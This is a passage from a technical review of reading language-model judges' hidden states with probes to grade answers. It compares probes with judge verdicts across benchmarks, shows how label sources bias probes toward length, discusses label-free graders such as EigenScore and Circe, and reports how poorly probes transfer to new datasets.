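Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on eight benchmarks of paired answers. For each benchmark, they computed a surface-confound score, which is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the lengths of the answers, tested on pairs it was not trained on. A score of 0.5 means that length does not help predict which answer people prefer. The table gives mean accuracy over the 50 judges.

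| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
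| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.721 |

The lens probe beats the raw verdict on all eight benchmarks, by 0.117 on average. It does better in 89% of the 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, and its average gain is positive in all 21 model families. However, running each pair in both orders and averaging the results already gives a gain of 0.048 without any labels. The lens probe beats this averaging by 0.07, with nearly all of the difference coming from the benchmarks at the top of the table. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, it does slightly worse than averaging.

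The gain rises with the surface-confound score. To measure how closely the two agree, one can rank the benchmarks by each and compute Spearman's rank correlation, where d is the difference between a benchmark's two ranks and n is the number of benchmarks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Datasets with higher surface-confound scores tend to have larger gains over the raw verdict, with a rank correlation of ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. RewardBench 2 has the highest score and LLMBar has the largest gain, and each differs by one place between the two rankings. Chatbot Arena and JudgeBench also differ by one place each, and PKU-SafeRLHF differs by two, so the squared differences add up to 8. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about once in 200 times. When Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the experiment with another random seed, the original scores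 and the new gains had a rank correlation of 0.95.

This correlation has two possible explanations. Mukherjee and Sitaram propose that surface features distort the judge's verdict, while its hidden states still contain a better assessment. Alternatively, a probe trained on a benchmark where length predicts the label can learn to use length. Both probably contribute. On LLMBar, a good part of the signal remained after surface features were removed. On RewardBench 2, which has the highest surface-confound score, the nine features alone predict the label 98% of the time, and a probe trained without them did only 0.086 better than one trained on shuffled labels.

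As a rule of thumb, Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend using a probe when the surface-confound score is at least about 0.75, and otherwise just averaging the verdict over both orders. Computing the score requires labeled pairs from the benchmark, so the rule can't be applied without them.

A probe can also show when to distrust a judge. On LLMBar, the judges' own confidence was worse than chance for deciding which verdicts to discard. Ranking pairs by the judge's confidence, measured as the size of its preference, scored 0.431 (higher is better), while ranking them by the probe's confidence scored 0.822.

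### What the judge uses

It is tempting to conclude that a judge "knew" the right answer and failed to say it. Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid this wording and separate three claims:

- Information is decodable if a probe can predict the human label from the hidden states.
- Hidden states influence the verdict if changing them changes the verdict.
- A judge used the information if it relied on what the probe reads to reach its verdict.

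Probes provide evidence only for the first claim. To test the second, Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 of the judges. They ran a judge on a pair of answers, ran it again with the answers swapped, then copied the hidden state at one layer from the second run into the first and let the remaining layers finish the computation. At the median, copying the state began to flip the verdict 58% of the way through the network, whereas the final verdict could not be read with the logit lens until 91%. The 58% figure is approximate because they tried only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

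The interventions also located some of the bias within the model. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, cut position bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing one direction from the hidden states eliminated the preference for longer answers. But agreement with the human labels did not improve, so correcting the bias was not enough to make the judge's verdict reflect the better assessment in its hidden states.

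In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar directions in judges that rate one answer at a time. They added misleading cues to otherwise unchanged answers, such as a label attributing the answer to GPT-2 or a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. For each kind of cue, they took the average change in the judge's hidden state as a direction. Moving the hidden state for a clean answer along that direction reproduced the biased score, and moving the state for a biased answer back restored the original score. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

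A classifier using these directions also predicted which scores would drop by at least a point. Its AUROC was 0.82 on three benchmarks outside its training data, compared with about 0.63 for text-only methods. This is a limited test of distribution shift because the questions were new but the types of cues were the same.

Neither study shows that a judge used the information a probe reads. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiments, the depth at which the verdict could be flipped was almost uncorrelated with how much a judge gained from a probe (ρ = 0.06). A grader can be accurate without meeting the third claim, because accuracy only requires that the hidden states predict the label.

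### Scoring one answer at a time

Most open-ended outputs come without a second answer for comparison, so it matters whether probes also help judges score single answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no benefit on two datasets, each with 80 human-rated answers in Indian languages. The correlation with human ratings was −0.006 for the judges' scores and 0.017 for the probe on the first dataset, and 0.013 and −0.053 on the second. They had predicted this, reasoning that a judge that sees only one answer can't be misled by differences in position or length.

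This is weak support for their explanation. The judges' scores did not correlate with the human ratings, so a probe had plenty of room to improve on them. With 80 answers, a single judge's correlation has a standard error of about 0.11, and a probe has very little to learn from. Xu and colleagues' results also contradict the reasoning, since their judges saw one answer at a time and surface cues still affected the scores.

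Two studies with more usable data found clear gains. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that experts rated on four criteria. Two judges of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored each summary from 1 to 5, using probability-weighted ratings rounded to whole numbers. Haldar and colleagues read the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they trained a probe on the 42 to 87 features that best separated good summaries from bad ones.

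The table gives agreement with the experts on 320 held-out summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
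| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe did better in seven of eight cases, although the differences for relevance are small enough to be noise. Probes on the full hidden states usually did about as well. The gain was largest for fluency, possibly because the judges' instructions penalized formatting problems and every summary in SummEval is in lower case. The experts evidently did not mind the lower case, and a probe trained on their ratings could learn to disregard it.

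Training on expert ratings explains only part of the probe's advantage over the judge's output. When Haldar and colleagues fitted a model to the judge's output using the same ratings, agreement improved but stayed below the probe's. Summaries of the same article, or by the same summarization system, also appear in both the training and the test data, so the probe could gain accuracy by recognizing which system wrote a summary.

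*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and Wu, 2026) scored user satisfaction in conversations with a commercial assistant at Alibaba. Its probe reads how the judge's hidden state differs between a favorable and an unfavorable description of the same conversation. On 700 sessions rated by experts, the probe on Qwen3-14B reached an alpha of 0.796, compared with 0.619 for the same model's written score and 0.733 for the written score of the much larger Qwen3-Max. The gain depended on resampling the training data to include more very good and very bad conversations. Without resampling, the probe's alpha fell to 0.615, no better than Qwen3-14B's written score.

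Sun and colleagues then retrained the probe on a public dataset to score the verbosity of answers. The probe reached 0.695, compared with 0.326 for Qwen3-14B's written score. They present this as evidence of robustness to new domains. Because they retrained the probe, the result shows that the method works in a second domain, but it doesn't show that a probe trained in one domain works in another.

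The source of the labels may explain these conflicting results better than the scoring format does. Haldar et al. and Sun et al. trained their probes on hundreds of ratings of the same kind they tested on, and the probes beat the judges' scores. Girrbach et al. trained on good-or-bad labels and tested on five-point ratings from other datasets, and two of their three probes did worse than the stated rating. Mukherjee and Sitaram broaden their own explanation to say that probes help whenever the error arises as the judge turns its hidden states into an output, whether because of surface features or badly calibrated rating probabilities.

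### Subjective writing

In creative writing, a judge model's preferences may differ from those of the people whose opinion matters. *JudgeBreak* (2026) compares probes with other graders in 95 settings, including fiction, summaries, safety and ten languages. Probes on Qwen3-32B picked the preferred text 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge. The probes had the best result in only 43 of the 95 settings, so large wins in some areas account for much of the difference.

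The largest wins were on creative writing rated by experts, where the probes chose the text the experts preferred in 96% of cases and reward models did so in only 11 to 15%. Reversing the reward models' choices would make them right in 85 to 89% of cases, which would reduce the probes' advantage from over 80 points to about 10. A few labels would be enough to show that the choices should be reversed, but a user without any labels would not know that the reward models were choosing the worse text.

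Probes can learn little from labels when the raters don't share a standard. Every method in *JudgeBreak* scored 57% or lower on preferences collected across cultures and on creativity ratings from Chatbot Arena. This is consistent with the small gains Mukherjee and Sitaram found on Chatbot Arena.

Essay grading has the added difficulty that the criteria change with the assignment. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to score essays written for assignments not in the training data. They report that hidden states still distinguish good essays from bad ones, and that the relevant directions vary with the trait and the type of essay. Separate probes for each trait may therefore be more useful than one probe for "quality", as Haldar and colleagues also found for summaries.

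### New judges and new data

The best results so far come from probes trained and tested on the same judge and the same kind of data. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether a probe transfers to a new judge by training it on 49 judges and applying it to a fiftieth, without using any of that judge's labels. The probe's accuracy was 0.08 higher than that of the new judge's own verdicts on LLMBar, but 0.01 lower on JudgeBench and 0.03 lower on RewardBench 2. A probe trained on the judge itself gains about 0.28 on LLMBar, so most of the benefit there was lost. *JudgeBreak* also found that the best layer to probe varied between model architectures, and that choosing the right layer added 8 percentage points on average.

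Changing the benchmark hurt performance more. A probe that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on LLMBar lost 0.29 when applied to RewardBench 2 and fell well below chance. It probably relied on a cue that points the other way on the new benchmark. When they trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth, the probe beat the judge's verdict in only one of the eight cases.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, are more optimistic. Their judge reads the same comparison twice, once followed by a statement that choice 1 is better and once by a statement that choice 2 is better. The probe uses the difference between the two hidden states at the final token:

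d = (h₁ − average of h₁) − (h₂ − average of h₂)

P(choice 1 is better) = sigmoid(w · d)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the topic of the texts, and removing the averages cancels the fixed difference between the words "1" and "2". Maiya and colleagues fitted w in two ways. The supervised probe learns w from labeled comparisons. The unsupervised probe uses the direction in which d varies most, assuming that this variation reflects the judge's evaluation. It needs no labels to find that direction, but it still needs some way to tell which end means "better".

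They trained each probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B using one of six datasets, then tested it on the other five. Three datasets concern the quality of summaries and stories, and three test common sense, for example by asking which of two endings fits a story. On the story endings, unsupervised probes trained on the other datasets had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99, and supervised ones had 0.71 to 0.99. On the summaries in SummEval, every unsupervised probe scored 0.76, and the supervised ones scored 0.58 to 0.77.

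The unsupervised directions were nearly the same whichever dataset they came from, which explains why their scores hardly varied. The supervised directions had little in common, and training on labels seems to have fitted them to features specific to each dataset. Even so, supervised probes from two of the common-sense datasets transferred as well as the unsupervised ones. Supervised probes usually outperformed unsupervised ones on data like their training data.

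Maiya and colleagues also used LLMBar, and their test is closer to what a user would face than Mukherjee and Sitaram's is. They trained only on the benchmark's ordinary pairs and tested on the adversarial ones. Prompting and both kinds of probe lost accuracy, but the probes lost less on all but one of the adversarial subsets. So a probe can resist misleading answers without having seen any in training.

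Differences between the two studies could explain why one found useful transfer and the other a collapse. Maiya and colleagues used contrasting prompts, which may remove features that Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes picked up. Their main transfer results also come from a single large model, while Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges of many sizes. The training data probably matter too. The shorter answer usually wins in LLMBar's adversarial pairs, so a probe trained on them can learn to favor short answers, a rule that fails elsewhere and is less likely to be learned from ordinary pairs.

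## Where the training labels come from, and graders that need none

A probe can learn surface cues such as length, and it can also learn the mistakes in its training labels. Its accuracy therefore depends on how the training outputs were labeled correct or incorrect.

### Sources of labels

Researchers get these labels in several ways:

- Exact match compares strings. It suits multiple-choice letters, but it rejects "Hartford, Connecticut" if the gold answer is "Hartford".
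- Word overlap gives partial credit. The most common measure, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that the output and the gold answer share in the same order.
- An entailment model estimates whether one text supports another. AlignScore, the usual choice, is a small language model trained for this task and for checking claims. It gives a score from 0 to 1.
- A judge model can compare the output with the gold answer and decide whether they mean the same thing.
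- For long texts, a judge model can check one claim at a time. Srey and colleagues gave their judge a reference web page for one set of biographies. For the other eight sets of texts, the judge had to rely on what it had learned in training.
- People can label outputs, but this is slow and they don't always agree.

To find out how good automatic labels are, researchers compare them with human ones. Raw agreement can mislead when most outputs are correct, so many studies use Cohen's kappa:

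κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

When Srey and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label a sample of claims about books, it marked every claim true. If 90% of claims are true, a judge that does this agrees with people 90% of the time, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0. A probe cannot learn from such labels because they contain no examples of errors. The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to label long texts instead.

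The table combines two checks against human judgment. Srey and colleagues compared labels with human judgments for 100 answers per dataset. Stacey and colleagues had one person choose the better of two answers and measured Somers' D, which is the share of pairs where the automatic score agrees with that person's choice minus the share where it disagrees. SciQ contains science questions, PopQA asks about little-known subjects, and XSum asks for short news summaries.

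| Label source | κ: TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA | Somers' D: TriviaQA | SciQ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | – | – | – | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Judge model | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

ROUGE-L and AlignScore look poor on SciQ in one study and good in the other. Srey and colleagues' cut-off probably explains much of the difference. They counted any answer scoring at least 0.5 as correct, while Somers' D depends only on which of two answers scores higher. ROUGE-L may rank answers to science questions well and still put many of them on the wrong side of 0.5.

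No automatic source agrees closely with the human on the summaries. With only 50 pairs, the 95% intervals are wide: 0.04 to 0.56 for AlignScore and 0.30 to 0.74 for the judge. So there is good evidence for using judge labels on short answers, but much less for using them on long ones.

### How length bias gets into a probe

ROUGE-L is usually reported as an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the output's words that match) with recall R (the share of the gold answer's words that match):

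F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the gold answer is "Hartford", the output "Hartford" has an F1 of 1. The output "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29 and it counts as wrong under the common cut-off of 0.3. The opposite error occurs when the gold answer is "Hartford, Connecticut" and the output is "New Haven, Connecticut", which scores 0.4 and counts as correct.

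*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested ROUGE-L on three sets of factual questions. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether they were right or wrong. Three people also labeled each of 200 answers. Compared with their labels, ROUGE-L caught 96% of the errors, but only 40% of the answers it marked wrong were wrong. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE-L and a judge model disagreed, so 40% is lower than it would be on ordinary data.

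Label errors can make a grader look better than it is. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors that are related to the grader's scores from errors that are not. Unrelated errors pull the grader's measured AUROC toward 0.5. For example, if a random 10% of the outputs labeled correct are wrong, and a random 10% of those labeled incorrect are right, a grader with a true AUROC of 0.80 will measure 0.74. These errors shrink every grader's margin over chance by the same proportion, so the ranking of graders doesn't change.

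If the label errors and the grader's errors share a cause, the ranking can change. For example, a grader that only measures length has a true AUROC of 0.5 on data where length is unrelated to correctness. If answers are labeled wrong exactly when they are long, its measured AUROC is 1.

Santilli and colleagues found this problem in practice when they tested eight graders on four models and four datasets. Answer length alone, used as a grader, did well with labels from word overlap or text similarity but came last with labels from judge models and AlignScore. Janiak and colleagues saw large drops in AUROC when they replaced ROUGE-L labels with a judge's. For Mistral 7B's answers to Google search questions, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure based on average token probability, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. They also found that repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which added no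 information, raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L from 0.85 to 0.96.

However, length can be a real signal. With judge labels, Janiak and colleagues still got an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69 from length alone, because wrong answers tended to be longer. A probe that uses length may therefore be detecting a real difference between right and wrong answers, but only where wrong answers are longer.

The same bias affects training. Random label errors mostly add noise, which more data can average out, but a probe can learn systematic errors as a pattern, and more data only helps it learn that pattern better. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels can fit them better by using signs of length in the hidden states, and a test that also uses ROUGE-L will give it a higher score for doing so.

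Two changes partly address this problem. Janiak and colleagues put five example answers in the prompt, which made the format more uniform and reduced the gap between the two kinds of labels for most graders. Using only ROUGE-L's recall avoids penalizing extra words, but Santilli and colleagues note that a model can then be marked correct for giving several answers, one of which is right.

Judge models are less biased by length, but still somewhat biased. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a judge's errors correlated weakly with text length (0.17). The errors of a detector that reads internal states correlated even more weakly with features of the output, at most 0.09. The detector also had a higher AUROC than the judge in all four length groups, so its advantage didn't come from length.

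### Changing the training labels

Stacey and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels matters by training the same probe on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states twice, once with AlignScore labels and once with labels from a GPT-5 judge. They scored each version against several kinds of test labels. The table gives PRR on new items from the training datasets. The short answers come from SciQ and TriviaQA, and the long ones from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions.

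| Answers | Training labels | Tested on AlignScore | Tested on ROUGE-L | Tested on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Short | Judge | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Long | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Long | Judge | −0.08 | −0.35 | 0.69 |

On short answers, both probes do reasonably well whichever labels are used to test them. On long answers, the probe trained on judge labels looks excellent when tested on judge labels, but it does no better than chance on AlignScore labels. It does clearly worse than chance on ROUGE-L labels, so it tends to give higher scores to answers that ROUGE-L scores lower.

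One possible cause is the form of the answers. Llama sometimes answers a PubMedQA question with a bare "yes" or "no". AlignScore gives these answers low scores, but a judge that compares meaning may well accept them. The two probes would then learn to associate the same easily detected feature with opposite grades. Stacey and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they found that telling bare answers from fuller ones is not enough to perform well on AlignScore.

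The result comes from one model, one long-answer dataset and one training run. The gap is much larger than the usual variation between runs. But nobody compared either set of PubMedQA labels with human judgments, so it is unclear which probe is the better grader.

Srey and colleagues ran a similar experiment on short answers from Qwen3-8B. They trained probes on ROUGE, AlignScore or judge labels and kept the test labels fixed. Training on judge labels consistently gave the highest AUROC, whether the probes read hidden states, attention or token probabilities. The test labels also came from the judge, which gave the probes trained on its labels an advantage. But the judge's labels matched a human's on 94 to 98% of these answers, so the advantage can't have been large, and judge labels are probably the best automatic choice for short answers.

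### When one judge labels both sets

Using the same judge to label both training and test data hides the judge's mistakes. Suppose there are 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, and the judge accepts 10 of the incorrect ones because they are fluent. A probe that copies the judge's labels perfectly has an AUROC of 1 on those labels. Its AUROC against the true labels is only 0.90, because it gives the 10 fluent errors the same score as the correct answers.

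This effect depends on how often the judge is wrong, so it is a minor concern for trivia but a serious one for long text, where judges agree less with people. It also applies to the small judges whose probes were trained to predict DeepSeek-V3's ratings and then tested on more of its ratings.

Using a different judge for the test labels helps show whether a probe has only learned the training judge's biases. For long texts, Srey and colleagues used Gemini to label the free-text answers for training and GPT-5.4 mini to label the test claims. Two language models may still share some errors, such as labeling the same popular misconception as true. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task. A few hundred human labels are too few to train a large model but enough to show whether a probe has learned more than the judge's biases.

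### Graders that learn from no correctness labels

Some researchers avoid the problem by building graders that use no labels. They choose a property that correct answers should have and measure it in the hidden states.

The probe that Burns and colleagues fitted in 2022 relies on logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". The probe assigns probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the statements are true. Training minimizes

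(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The two terms sum to 0.01 when p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, and to 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5.

The formula gives the same result if "true" and "false" are swapped, so someone still has to decide which label is which. Other features that differ between the two statements could also satisfy the formula. A description of Tiztoutine has no single opposite, so a user would first have to break it into claims. The method is now mainly of historical interest for grading open-ended text, although the contrasting prompts that Maiya and colleagues gave their judges use a similar idea.

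EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on consistency instead. The model answers the same question K times, and the method takes one hidden-state vector from each answer. If the answers mean the same thing, the vectors should be similar. The score is

EigenScore = (1/K) × [log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_K]

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the K × K covariance matrix of the vectors, with a small constant added to keep the logarithms finite. A higher score means more spread and a greater risk of error. For two answers whose vectors each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, and the score is −1.96. If the covariance is 0.2, the eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.8, and the score is −0.02.

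EigenScore gives a reassuring score to a model that makes the same mistake every time. It also multiplies the computation needed for generation, by ten in Janiak and colleagues' tests. In those tests, its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. With example answers in the prompt and labels from a judge, its AUROC was 0.75 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. The average length of the sampled answers gave 0.72 and 0.71, so length may account for much of EigenScore's performance.

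### Chain-of-Embedding

Chain-of-Embedding needs only one answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, observed that hidden states change from layer to layer in different ways for correct and incorrect answers. The method averages the hidden states over all tokens of the answer at each layer, which gives a path h₀, h₁, …, h_L through the network. For each step it computes a distance and an angle, both relative to the change from the first point to the last:

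d_l = distance(h_(l−1), h_l) / distance(h₀, h_L)

a_l = angle(h_(l−1), h_l) / angle(h₀, h_L)

The simpler version of the score, CoE-R, is the average of d_l − a_l over the L steps. The distances add up to the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance, and the angles add up to the total turning divided by the direct angle. If a 32-layer model's path is 3 times the straight-line distance and its total turning is 2.5 times the direct angle, the score is (3 − 2.5) / 32, or about 0.016. A second version, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow with length d_l and direction a_l, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result.

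A higher score is supposed to indicate a correct answer, though there is no obvious reason why it should, unlike with the consistency of repeated answers. Results also vary a lot between studies. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions, CoE-R and CoE-C, on five models and found average AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on the type of question. Srey and colleagues found only 0.55 for CoE-R and 0.53 for CoE-C, even after using labels to fit a probe to each score. Miao and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, while Srey and colleagues asked for the final answer only, and the path may carry more information when the model has written out its reasoning.

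### Circe

Circe, published in November 2026, adds two signals to this path. Each layer of the network has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. At each layer, Miao and colleagues run the feed-forward part F with and without the attention update a:

Δm = F(h + a) − F(h)

The difference Δm is the effect of attention on the feed-forward output. The first new signal, component interaction consistency (CIC), measures whether Δm points in the same direction as the attention updates one to four layers earlier. It is an average of cosine similarities, so it can range from −1 to 1. The second, likelihood confidence (LC), is 1 / (1 + NLL), where NLL is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. With the path score (RG, nearly identical to CoE-R), these give

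Circe = (1 − λ) × [α × CIC + (1 − α) × RG] + λ × LC

after CIC and RG have been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The calculation added 18% to the time Llama 3 8B needed to answer a GSM8K question.

Circe's AUROC averaged 0.72 over five models and six benchmarks. The path score alone reached 0.66. Leaving out CIC, the new signal, reduced the full score to 0.70, so CIC adds about 0.02 to what the other two signals provide. Miao and colleagues compared Circe with 12 other methods but not with answer length, so it is unclear how much of the 0.72 could be due to length.

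Miao and colleagues also compared Circe with two supervised methods that read hidden states. ITI, which was designed to steer a model toward truthful answers, uses probes trained on candidate answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. MIND uses a classifier trained on labels made automatically from Wikipedia. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3 8B's own answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

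| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI (supervised) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| MIND (supervised) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| CoE-R | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| CoE-C | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Circe | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Both supervised methods are close to chance, while the other three stay above 0.55 everywhere. Miao and colleagues conclude that label-free signals transfer more consistently across tasks. The comparison shows that a classifier trained on the wrong data can do worse than a method that needs no training. ITI fails even on TruthfulQA, whose questions it was trained on, apparently because the model's internal states differ between answers written by someone else and answers it produces itself.

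This comparison is not a fair test of supervised graders in general, because neither supervised method was trained on the model's own answers to any of these benchmarks. Miao and colleagues did use labeled answers to a fifth of the questions in each benchmark, including GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, to set Circe's α and λ separately for mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. They tried 5,151 combinations and kept the one that beat the strongest rival most often. The resulting weights differ widely, with CIC getting 76% for knowledge questions and 7% for reasoning. They accurately call the method training-free because it fits no classifier, but a user with no labels would have to guess the weights.

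A fairer test would train a probe on those same labeled answers. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labels were enough for a useful probe on familiar data, and a fifth of GSM8K or MATH probably contains at least that many. Other studies suggest that such a probe would do better. LiLaVe scored 0.86 on GSM8K, compared with 0.76 for Circe, and a version of LiLaVe trained only on linear equations nearly matched Circe, although the models and prompts were not identical. In Srey and colleagues' tests, a linear probe on averaged hidden states had an AUROC of 0.83 on familiar data, 0.28 higher than the better version of Chain-of-Embedding.

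## Transfer to other datasets, other tasks and harder questions

A trained probe usually beats a label-free grader on data like its training set. But a user who needs to grade answers without a key typically has gold answers only for a different set of questions. To study this, Stacey and colleagues built a test suite called ProbeDrift and used it to train more than 2,000 probes, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The probes lost most of their accuracy on new data.

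### Five distances from the training data

ProbeDrift has six test datasets. SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, have short answers that average about two words. The answers in PubMedQA and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, count as long but average only 38 words, far fewer than a four-paragraph description of a town.

For each test dataset, Stacey and colleagues trained probes on five different sets of 1,800 examples. When the test dataset is TriviaQA, these are:

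- In distribution: other TriviaQA questions.
- Leave-one-out: 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, covering both question answering and summarization.
- One dataset, same task: medical questions from MedQUAD.
- Several datasets, different task: 600 examples from each of three summarization datasets.
- One dataset, different task: summaries of dialogues from SamSum.

The table gives PRR for SAPLMA reading the middle layer. The sequence probability baseline has only one score per row because it needs no training.

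| Answers and model | In distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several, different task | One dataset, different task | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Llama | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Short, Gemma | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Long, Llama | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Long, Gemma | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.10 |

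On short answers, the baseline beats the probe after every kind of shift, and for Gemma even in distribution. Stacey and colleagues tested 11 other trained graders under four kinds of shift on two models, and only one of the 88 results beat the baseline, by 0.59 to 0.57. On long answers, the probe usually scores above the baseline, but both are so close to chance that neither is much use.

On short answers, training on medical questions reduced performance more than training on summaries did, even though summarization is a different task, so the losses don't grow steadily from left to right. CoQA accounts for much of this. With Llama, the probe scored 0.03 on CoQA after training on medical questions and 0.33 after training on several sets of summaries. On TriviaQA, it scored higher after training on medical questions (0.46) than after training on summaries (0.36). One possible reason is that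 a CoQA answer, like a summary, has to agree with a text in the prompt, while a TriviaQA answer depends on knowledge stored in the model. If so, the name of the task is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer.

Small differences in the table may be noise, because each figure comes from one training run per dataset. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the training five times on a smaller group of datasets, the standard deviation after a change of task was 0.05. The five runs averaged 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the single run, so the published figures may be slightly too favorable to the probe. Measured against a judge model's labels, the probe's score dropped less on short answers, but it still fell from 0.68 to between 0.31 and 0.55.

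Training the middle-layer probe on four times as many examples of the same kind helped little. On the smaller group of datasets, its PRR rose from 0.36 to 0.40 in the leave-one-out setting and from 0.30 to 0.32 after a change of task.

### Why earlier papers disagreed

Before ProbeDrift, some papers reported that probes transfer well and others that they fail. Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers published since 2024, of which 13 tested probes on new data. In seven of the 13, the new method beat every baseline, but none of those seven included both of the baselines that are hardest to beat, a score based on token probabilities and a simple probe on a middle layer. Only one of the 13 included both, and its method did not beat every baseline.

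About half of the 13 papers tested only one kind of shift, often a mild one. Such tests can be misleading, as they were for HUQ-SATMD, a method that combines the sequence probability with a probe that measures how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of the training examples. Its developers tested it in the leave-one-out setting, where it scores 0.59 on short answers with both Llama and Gemma. When Stacey and colleagues trained it on a single dataset from the same task, it scored −0.14 and 0.00.

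Whether probes appear to transfer well can also depend on the choice of datasets. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained probes on multiple-choice questions and tested them on RACE, a set of reading comprehension exams. With Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on RACE itself reached an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on the academic questions in MMLU transferred fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.67, but one trained on SWAG, which asks how an everyday scene continues, reached only 0.52. The model matters too, since probes trained on RACE, MMLU and SWAG scored 0.79, 0.73 and 0.64 with Mistral 7B.

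Results for code are similarly mixed. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) found that predictions of whether a program is correct carry over between benchmarks better than predictions of whether a model's verdict on the program is right.

### Design choices that matter under shift

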